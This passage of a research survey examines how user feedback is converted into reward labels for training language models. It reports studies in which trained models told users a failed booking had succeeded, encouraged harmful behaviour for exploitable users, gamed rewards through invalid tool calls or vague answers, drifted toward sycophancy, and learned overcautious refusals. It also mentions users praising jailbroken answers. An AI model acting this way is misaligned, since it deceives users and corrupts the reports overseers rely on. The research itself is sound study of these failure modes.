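Mined praise may also have given some refusals positive labels, for instance when a user ignored a refusal and thanked the model a turn later. With the refusal correction, adding mined praise raised accuracy on harmful prompts from 68.3% to 90.4%. Without the correction, it lowered accuracy from 39.7% to 28.5%, so mined praise can't simply have added positive labels to refusals. Peng and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone could check this by counting the labels on its refusals.

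### How users react to refusals

The dislike of refusals also appears in data that no converter has processed. Kireyev cites a study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for responses that weren't refusals.

Some of this gap may come from the prompts, because models refuse risky requests more often and the people who make them may behave differently anyway. Kireyev separated the effect of the refusal from that of the prompt by using the randomness in models' answers, since a model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. For Koala-13B, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Among similar prompts, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

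After this adjustment, refusals made users significantly less likely to continue in seven of 13 comparisons, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A labelling scheme that counts continuing as approval would therefore penalise some models' refusals even if nobody complained. Correcting the labels on complaints wouldn't fix this, because a user who leaves after a refusal sends no message to label.

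But refusals don't explain most complaints. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 at random from each of two chat collections, and found similar refusal rates in all three groups. In WildChat, each group contained fewer than ten refusals, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the rate was about 2.5%, or 25 refusals per group, so a doubling would probably have shown up. Complaints about refusals therefore seem to be a small part of users' feedback. They matter because the reward model's training data contains so few other examples about refusals.

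### Praise for jailbreaks

Users can also reward a model for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, to score the prompts behind praised, criticised and randomly chosen responses. In both collections, the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than those behind the other two groups. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

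They also scored how well written and specific the prompts were. In WildChat, the prompts behind praised responses had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were thanking the model for solving hard, concrete problems. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, such prompts had the lowest average quality, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, who praised it to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. This praise is partly a tactic, so the user may not mean it as a judgement of the response.

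The size of the toxicity difference is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini, which selected the praised responses, converted feedback into labels unreliably. If many of the responses it selected hadn't drawn praise, the true difference would be larger than the measured one, unless its mistakes were related to toxicity. Liu and colleagues responded to the problem by using only negative feedback in their later training experiments.

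Votes in Chatbot Arena show a similar pattern. *EvalTree* (2025) examined pairs in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged one response as toxic and not the other. Voters preferred the flagged response in 50.9% of these pairs and the other response in 28.0%, and called a tie in 21.1%. If a developer dropped the ties and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to the rest, the flagged response would score about 0.6 higher on average. The unflagged response was often a refusal, so voters may have chosen the flagged one more because it answered the prompt than because it was toxic. Some of the flagged text may also have been harmless, such as a violent scene in a story.

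Peng and colleagues' correction re-examines only complaints, so a dangerous answer keeps its top score of 4 if the user thanks the model for it. Leaving flagged conversations out of the data should remove the most obvious cases.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, tried to keep harmful preferences out of the data without judging each comment. Their converter, GPT-4o, finds messages that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction and summarises what the user wants. A model then writes a new response to suit the user, and this response becomes the preferred one in a pair. Because some users want harmful content, the model is also given the instruction "The response should be safe", and a moderation tool filters out some conversations. If this works, when a user complains about a justified refusal, the preferred response will be a better refusal, and the pair won't teach the policy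 to comply. But the method depends on whether the model that writes the response can recognise what is unsafe.

Models may miss more harm in friendly messages. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested models on readers' comments about crowdsourced fact-checks. On average, they caught 65.5% of the toxic comments that opposed a correction and 42.9% of those that supported it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 of 0.805 for toxic comments overall. Judging whether an assistant's answer is dangerous is a different task, but a check on praised responses should include messages from polite, grateful users.

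### Requests that suit only one user

A reasonable complaint can still be a bad guide to what other people want. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A converter would correctly label this a correction with details. But penalising the original recipe would teach the model that people who ask for pasta recipes want vegan ones.

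The problem is worse because satisfied users rarely write back. If 100 people ask for a pasta recipe and four then ask for a vegan one, the log may contain four complaints and no praise. Shi and colleagues' method would turn each complaint into a pair that ranks a vegan recipe above an ordinary one. Each prompt would include only the conversation before the first recipe, so it wouldn't mention that the user was vegan.

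Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed their Gemini 3 Flash filter to remove feedback that isn't relevant to other users. Its prompt defines factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information as relevant, but not matters of taste or details of the user's own situation. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant, and the filter discarded the rest.

The human who checked a sample of these verdicts accepted 86.1% of them, and 92% of those on familiar subjects. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewer saw its verdicts and reasoning, and it is easier to accept a plausible argument than to reach the same conclusion independently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report how often the model wrongly discarded useful feedback and how often it wrongly kept personal requests.

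The filter can also discard a widespread complaint as personal. Its prompt gives "Make it shorter" as an example of feedback that doesn't apply to everyone. This is probably a matter of taste if one user in 100 says it, but if 40 do, the response is too long for a large share of users. A filter that reads each comment separately will discard all 40. Developers could avoid this by grouping similar complaints and counting them before deciding which are personal.

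Another option is to keep the request and add the user's condition to the prompt. A vegan recipe is a better response to "Give me a vegan pasta recipe" no matter who asks, so this change turns a personal complaint into a generally valid one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that subjective feedback might be useful for personalisation.

Estimates of how much feedback is personal differ. Peng and colleagues built a test set by manually checking about 1,000 examples and removing negative ones that either of two researchers attributed to personal preference, which left 948. If half of the original examples were negative, they removed roughly 10% of the negative feedback, compared with the 52% that Gemini discarded. The two studies used different definitions and data, but a developer's training data would still depend heavily on which filter they copied.

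### Who should decide that a complaint is unjustified?

Correcting a user's complaint about a refusal implies that the user was wrong, whereas removing a vegan's request from general training data doesn't. The correction is more controversial because it replaces the user's judgement with the converter's.

The main argument for doing so is that other people may bear the harm. Someone who wants help with fraud has reason to object to a refusal, and the potential victims aren't in the conversation. Users' views on refusals may also depend more on the response they got than on the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) measured what participants thought a model should have done. How the model had responded explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, while the intent behind the request explained only 0.04%.

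However, some refusals are wrong, and user complaints are one of the few ways to find out which. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as containing moral judgements that reflect values the model learned or its developers built in. The model that converts feedback into labels has such values too. If it is overcautious about the same topics as the model that refused, it will dismiss valid complaints and turn them into rewards for excessive caution.

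Users may also have information that the converter lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given a user's feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the versions written with and without the feedback, it chose the fixed one only 54.6% of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it chose the version that addressed the complaint only 34% of the time. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also judged whether the complaint was addressed, and humans often disagreed with those judgments.

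This evidence is most relevant to complaints about facts and code. A programmer who reports that a script crashes has seen it crash, and a converter shouldn't overrule that report because the script looks correct. Users who complain about a refusal may know their intentions, but they can't prove them, and the same answer would also go to people with worse intentions. Overriding complaints about refusals of clearly dangerous requests is therefore more defensible than overriding complaints about quality.

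Peng and colleagues' prompt goes further by allowing the converter to make its own assessment of the response when a user's message is unclear. The converter can record a high-quality response as positive engagement, and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as an explicit rejection. Those labels enter the dataset as human feedback even though they reflect only the converter's assessment. Peng and colleagues don't report how many there are.

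For borderline refusals, a developer could discard the complaint instead of reversing it, since a mistaken deletion loses only one example, while a mistaken reversal rewards a bad refusal. But the training data might then contain too few approved refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing is ever right. Comparing the two options would require only one more training run, and people could read all 572 examples.

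Discarding or reversing the label also loses information about what the user objected to. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people reacted most negatively to blunt refusals and least negatively to partial compliance (providing some of what the user asked for). So even when a refusal was justified, the complaint may show how to improve it without providing anything dangerous.

Developers could at least make these decisions easier to inspect. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model only classifies specified attributes of each prompt and response, and written rules turn those attributes into a preference. Anyone who disagrees with a label can see whether it came from a rule or from the model's classification. Lyu and Rahmani point out that the classifications can still be wrong. A policy they trained on 465 pairs labeled this way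 refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

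## How training on a wrong reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the policy writes, so a reward model can misjudge many other responses without affecting the policy. Even one kind of error can do a lot of damage if the policy often writes responses that trigger it. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore isn't enough to predict how training will change the policy.

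### Why common responses matter most

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified training process with one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Each response has a logit, a number that sets how probable it is relative to the others. In the simplest case, where the responses have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

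push = probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest are bad, with a reward of −1. Suppose the policy initially writes the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and bad ones 79%. Its average reward is then −0.62.

| Response | Push with correct rewards | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
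|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.62 = +0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 × 1.42 = +0.284 | 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre response gets a push more than 17 times as strong as the best response does, only because the policy produces it more often. As the mediocre response takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.8, so the best response's advantage shrinks towards 0.2 while its probability also falls. Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay training for any length of time if the best response starts out rare enough. When the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response gets a positive push, and the policy moves directly towards it.

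### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues use this reasoning to sort reward errors by their effect on training.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write it (reward hacking) |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
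| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Usually harmless |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can be helpful: the policy doesn't stall on it |

A converter that misses most of the thanks users give for dull but adequate answers might therefore do no harm, and might even help. A developer can't count on this, because it depends on whether the policy also writes better answers and whether those answers are rewarded.

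The exemption for rare responses also applies only to responses the policy rarely writes to a given prompt. Refusals are rare in chat logs overall, but a policy may refuse most requests for help with fraud, so wrong labels on refusals can matter a great deal for those requests. And the proof covers only a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer the response has to be at the start, with the highest allowed probability falling exponentially.

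The theory assumes a very simple policy and exact averages instead of samples, so Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with real language models. They trained four small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for the true reward. Then they checked how well each reward model's accuracy predicted the improvement in true reward. Their adjusted accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently help, so the experiments support that part of the theory less well.

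They also tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two rules in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each rule followed, and the other gave 1 only if the response followed both. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that rule with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases, only partial credit worked. Satisfaction scales also give partial credit. On the four-level scale in *WildReward*, a response that merely keeps the user asking questions gets a 3, so a policy could learn to do only that.

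### When the policy outgrows the reward model

As the policy changes during training, it starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports how this happened over 15 versions of a social chat model, which its developers trained from Llama 3.1 and tested on real users.

A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 chose the preferred response 72.5% of the time in the latest batch of that data, but only 56% to 58% of the time in the next three batches. On data from interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. Changes in what people were talking about may explain some of the drop, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

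A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. But in a randomised test, people who used version 12 engaged with it 2.9% less than people who used the previous version. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Emoji use rose sharply in version 12, but it had also done so in version 11, which raised engagement by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the drop in engagement.

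The developers now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They based that threshold largely on one bad version, and engagement is a poor measure of response quality. Still, that version is evidence from real use that a policy can score much better on the learned reward while doing worse on the outcome its developers wanted.

### Two studies of wrong answers in maths training

Researchers can study wrong rewards more precisely on questions with checkable answers, because they can corrupt a known share of the answer key. Two studies did this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong answers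 did about as well as models trained on clean data.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Maths | Maths, science and graph puzzles |
| Source of the wrong answers | The model's own wrong answers, rechecked | The model's most frequent wrong answer to each question |
| Training questions | 12,769 in the all-wrong set | Usually 2,048, all of which the model could sometimes solve |
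| Loss of accuracy | 1.5% with 10% noise, rising to 9.8% with 100% | Little up to 30% noise in most settings, clear losses from 50% in some |

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do. A loss of 1.5% is measurable, but it would look "close to clean" on a graph of training curves. Both teams used the same basic training method, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

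Right answers mislabelled as wrong explain little of the difference in results. Zhu and Kang started with a dataset that earlier researchers had described as entirely wrong. They checked it using GPT-5 Pro, a second model as a judge and manual review, and discarded 16.4% of it, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right but written differently from the answer key or missing from it. If the wrong answers used by Rahman and colleagues had the same flaw, their 30% noise would be about 25%. But their Qwen models kept most of their gains on maths and science with up to 70% noise, which would be about 59% after the same correction.

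The choice of model seems to matter more. Llama's performance fell at 50% noise, even though its training reward on maths rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones. Rahman and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, and found that Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers. After they trained a base Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of maths text and on worked solutions, it improved even with 70% noise. A noise level that one model tolerates may therefore be far too high for another.

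Some of the apparent tolerance may also be unrelated to the labels. Zhu and Kang found that training Qwen on entirely wrong answers helped it about as much as rewarding it only for putting its answer in the right format. A model that already knows a lot of maths can gain from that kind of practice whatever the labels are.

Random numbers were far worse training labels than plausible wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, Qwen ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. This is surprising because Qwen would rarely write those numbers, and Shang and colleagues' theory suggests that such errors should hardly matter. The reason may be that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards. If only one of 16 answers happens to match the key, that answer gets a score of almost 4,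 so a rare accidental match causes a large update.

### How far maths answers resemble comments

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. A method that corrects for a known noise rate didn't consistently help, which fits the earlier finding that such corrections fail when the error rate varies.

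Mistakes in an answer key are mostly scattered, and a wrong answer to one question doesn't teach the model a general preference. But a converter that mistakes politeness for approval in comments can push the policy in the same direction on thousands of prompts, much as the length-dependent flips did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern for sycophancy, where a reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user and the policy then amplifies that preference.

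The policy also can't change an answer key the way it can change a user's reaction. Rahman and colleagues tested something a little closer to the user case by rewarding each answer for matching the most common answer among the policy's own samples. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which always matched the most common answer. Only the models specialised in maths gained from this reward.

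So neither study gives a noise threshold that a developer could apply to a converter, because their limits are for tasks with a fixed answer key, which a conversation doesn't have.

### Training from live conversations

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps training the assistant's model while people use it. After each response, a judge model reads what happened next, either the user's reply or a tool's output, and scores the response +1, 0 or −1. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences.

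If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge would probably return −1 and a hint about checking files. The score makes the whole response less likely. The system also adds the hint to the prompt, measures how this changes the probability of each word, and trains the model to reproduce those changes without the hint.

Some of the judge's instructions are debatable. They list "the user moves on" as a good sign but an unrelated follow-up as neutral, and the same message can fit both descriptions. Any request for a change counts as negative, even if the user only thought of the change after seeing a good response. The prompt includes the response and the reaction but not the user's original request, so the judge cannot check whether a message repeats that request, even though repetition is one of the main signs of dissatisfaction on its list.

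Ordinary reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same prompt. A live conversation has only one, so the system uses the score without subtracting an average. If the judge gives +1 to nearly every turn because most users move on, training mostly reinforces whatever the model already does.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users played by a language model: a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments. Each user had a preference that they didn't state in their first message. The table shows the average number of sessions before the assistant's first response met the preference in three sessions in a row. The model was Qwen3-4B, which also served as the judge.

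| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores notes instead of training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stores notes instead of training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked best when the users shared a model. With separate models, the combination was no faster than keeping notes. The preferences were also easy to detect from surface features of the text. The student disliked bold type and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!".

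The experiment shows that a small model can learn a plainly stated style preference within about a dozen sessions. It doesn't measure how often the judge misread a reaction, or whether the comments on the homework were still accurate. A larger judge made almost no difference, probably because the simulated users complained so clearly that there was little to misread. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model trained this way.

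### How a misreading can spread

Once a policy trains on its users' reactions, an error that was rare at first can become common. The invented figures below compare two ways of answering, scored by a converter that counts moving on as approval (+1) and a complaint as disapproval (−1). A direct answer is sometimes wrong, and users correct it when it is. A vague answer gives them little to correct, so many give up and move on.

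| | Direct answers | Vague answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, moves on | 70% | 40% |
| Gives up, moves on | 0% | 50% |
| Complains | 30% | 10% |
| Average score from the converter | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Average score with correct labels | +0.4 | −0.2 |

If the policy gives vague answers 2% of the time, the converter misreads only 1% of all reactions, and a test would find it 99% accurate. But vague answers score higher, so training makes them more common. By the formula above, training pushes toward vague answers about eight times as strongly when they make up 20% of answers as when they make up 2%. At 90%, the same converter misreads 45% of reactions. The average recorded score has risen from 0.41 to 0.76, while the average score with correct labels has fallen from 0.39 to −0.14.

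The policy can learn this without knowing how the converter works, because training reinforces the vague answers it occasionally writes. The developer would see the reward rise, and the converter would still score 99% when retested on old conversations.

### Experiments on feedback loops

The best-known test of such a loop predates the systems described above. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the conversations that simulated users had rated best and worst. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often told them the booking had succeeded.

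In another setting, some users discussing personal problems rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, because those tests contained nothing that would trigger the harmful advice.

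Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful advice, though it improved the benchmark scores.

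These results show that training can produce manipulation when the feedback rewards it. They don't establish how often real users give such feedback, because language models played all the users, and in most of the settings every user was exploitable. The simulated users' ratings were the labels, so the errors were target errors, not a converter's misreadings. The same mechanism suggests that a policy would also learn to exploit a converter's misreadings, but the experiments didn't test this.

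A later example from a deployed product supports part of that inference. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that when it trained its Composer model on real-time interactions, it originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer came to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, when part of the reward depended on the model's edits, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

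Many converters leave some user reactions out of training. OpenClaw-RL doesn't train on a score of 0, and Peng and colleagues discard neutral messages. When a policy's response is likely to draw a complaint, the policy can avoid a penalty by writing one that leaves the user's reaction unclear. Training could therefore favour responses that are hard to judge, even if the converter labels every clear reaction correctly.

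One encouraging result comes from the shape-selection game by Chen and colleagues, which used real people and a real converter. The converter stayed just as accurate through repeated retraining. But the model playing the game couldn't write anything, so it couldn't flatter its partner, hide a mistake or wear the partner down. A similar test with a chat assistant would have people label the reactions to each new version of the assistant, to see whether the converter's errors grow where its scores are highest.

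## Training on the words instead of a label

Any label scheme drops part of a comment such as "better, but you ignored the second file again". Several research teams therefore skip the label and give a model the whole comment during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods on a scale from keeping the full text to reducing it to one number. Keeping the full text preserves what a label would drop, but a model still has to interpret what the user meant.

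### Rewriting the response

Liu and colleagues tried the most direct method on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini first looked for messages that contained a complaint. It then used the user's request, the original response and the complaint to write a better response. They trained a smaller model on the original requests paired with the new responses. If a user had complained that a plot's y-axis had no label, the smaller model would learn to label the axis without being asked.

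GPT-4o-mini is stronger than most of the models that wrote the original responses, so its rewrites would probably be better than the originals even without the complaints. To separate the effect of the complaints from that of the stronger model, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini answer each request from scratch, without the old response or the complaint. A reward model scored the rewrite higher than the from-scratch answer in only 19% of cases on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% on WildChat. When the researchers also gave the reward model the complaint, these figures rose to 48% and 44%.

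This comparison changes two things, because the rewriter saw the flawed response as well as the complaint, and the flawed response may have done some of the harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. They reproduced the call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure, mainly because they could copy it from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini may copy less, but seeing an old answer can still make its new one more similar.

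Liu and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per run. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to the 80 fairly short questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench. The table compares training on from-scratch answers with training on rewrites, both for requests that had drawn complaints.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, rewrites | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, rewrites |
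|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The MT-Bench score rose in three of the four cases when the complaints were used, but the WildBench score fell in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score ended below its 26.0 from before any training.

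Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows them less closely. That is plausible, because the smaller model's training data leaves out the complaint. The data pairs a request for a plot with a response that has a labelled axis, so the model may learn to add things nobody asked for. GPT-4o-mini also detected complaints unreliably. If it mistook a new request for a complaint, the rewrite would partly answer a question that wasn't in the prompt.

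### Pairing the rewrite with the original

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turn rewrites into preference data in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. GPT-4o first sorts the follow-up messages in WildChat into four types. About 27% of all user messages are "re-attempts with feedback", such as "Could you provide more details?" For each of these, Llama-3.1-8B revises the response, and the researchers rank the revision above the original. They add a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations and train Llama on the pairs with DPO.

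They tested each model on later conversations from 100 users, using OpenAI's o3 to compare its responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, a model trained on rewrites made from scratch, without the comments, won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites that used the comments won 52.0%. Training without the comments therefore produced about 70% of the improvement. On two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using the comments added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

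The method also depends on a numerical score. It discards any revision that a reward model scores lower than the original, and a second filter removes low-quality examples. Without this filtering, training improved the win rate by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the conversations, including harmful feedback and comments that contradict the original request.

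To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama. This may introduce attribution errors, because a user who asked ChatGPT for more details might have had no reason to ask Llama for them.

In a separate test on maths, simulated users only pointed out where a solution went wrong, for example in step 3. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues report no from-scratch comparison for this test, so it's unclear how much the comments contributed.

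### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues train a model, which they call a "feedback-conditional policy", to write the answer that would draw a given comment. In the first stage, a base model answers questions and GPT-5-nano comments on the answers. The model then trains to reproduce each answer from the question and the comment. Bad answers are useful too, because they are paired with unfavourable comments. To get a good answer after training, a user puts a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", before the question.

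In the second stage, the model answers new questions conditioned on favourable comments. GPT-5-nano reviews these answers, and the model trains on each answer paired with its actual review. If GPT-5-nano finds an answer conditioned on "Correct and clear" confusing, the model learns to associate that answer with the criticism instead.

In theory, the first stage produces a model that follows

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P₀(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer),

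where P₀ is the base model's probability. Suppose the base model answers correctly 30% of the time, and reviewers write "Correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Asking for that comment then gives a right answer with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the reviewers also praised 40% of the wrong answers, the probability would be only 49%. If they praised wrong answers more often than right ones, asking for praise would make the model worse than before.

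With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, which used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%, so training on comments worked about as well as training on scores. The model had also learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when it contained a scathing one.

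GPT-5-nano, rather than people, wrote the comments in these experiments, and the training still relied partly on scores. The researchers selected one right and one wrong answer to each question for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the favourable comments. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. Praise for concise answers also destabilised the second stage, because the model kept making its answers shorter. Removing comments about length solved this.

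### Judging each word in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't write a new response at all. They add the user's follow-up to the prompt as "a future user message", and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the response that the user already received:

signal for a word = log P(word | conversation, follow-up) − log P(word | conversation).

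Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. The model is its own teacher, so this is a form of self-distillation. OpenClaw-RL uses a similar calculation, but with hints that a judge writes.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only". Suppose the objection raises the model's probability of "YES" from 80% to 90% and lowers its probability of continuing after "YES" from 50% to 2%. The signals are about +0.1 and −3.2, so training mainly discourages the extra words. A single negative label would count against the whole response, including the correct "YES".

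They trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues' converter had identified as containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy at following precise instructions (IFEval) rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains of 1.4 and 0.6 points on these two tests, and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell by 0.6. Part of the benefit therefore came from using the converter to select conversations that contained feedback.

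Kleine Buening and colleagues also inspected the signals for 24 follow-ups. When a user had asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero, as they should be after a change of topic. This is an advantage over schemes that must label the message neutral or approving. But 24 examples are too few to show how often the method gets a follow-up wrong, and changes of topic sometimes produced a weakly positive signal.

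The wording of a comment can also affect which words training penalises. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with different kinds of feedback. Critiques that copied the correct steps and fixed the wrong ones worked best, with 35.8% of answers correct, compared with 30.6% when the model saw a reference solution. The test had only 30 problems, so the gap is uncertain. Training with the reference solution penalised almost every word of a fully correct answer because the solution phrased the same reasoning differently, which helps explain the gap.

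Even approval could have this effect. When the critique was "This step is correct" and didn't repeat the step, the signals for the correct words were mostly negative. Users rarely repeat the parts of a response they liked, so their praise could have a similar effect in chat, though Kara and Ersoy didn't test that.

### Did the judges miss the benefit?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that users' comments improve responses but that automatic judges don't detect the improvement. In their experiment, a model revises the same flawed response twice, once with the user's comment and once without. This tests the comment more fairly than Liu and colleagues' from-scratch comparison, because both versions start from the old response.

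In 2,000 cases, the researchers planted an error in a good response, and a simulated user then explained how to fix it. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations, with personal requests filtered out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro first read the comment and judged whether each revision had dealt with it. It then compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which Gemini judged, in the first test, that only the revision written with the comment had dealt with it. All figures are percentages.

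| Cases and model that revised | Solved without the comment | Solved with the comment | Judge preferred the only version that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Real comments, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 34 |
| Real comments, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 54 |

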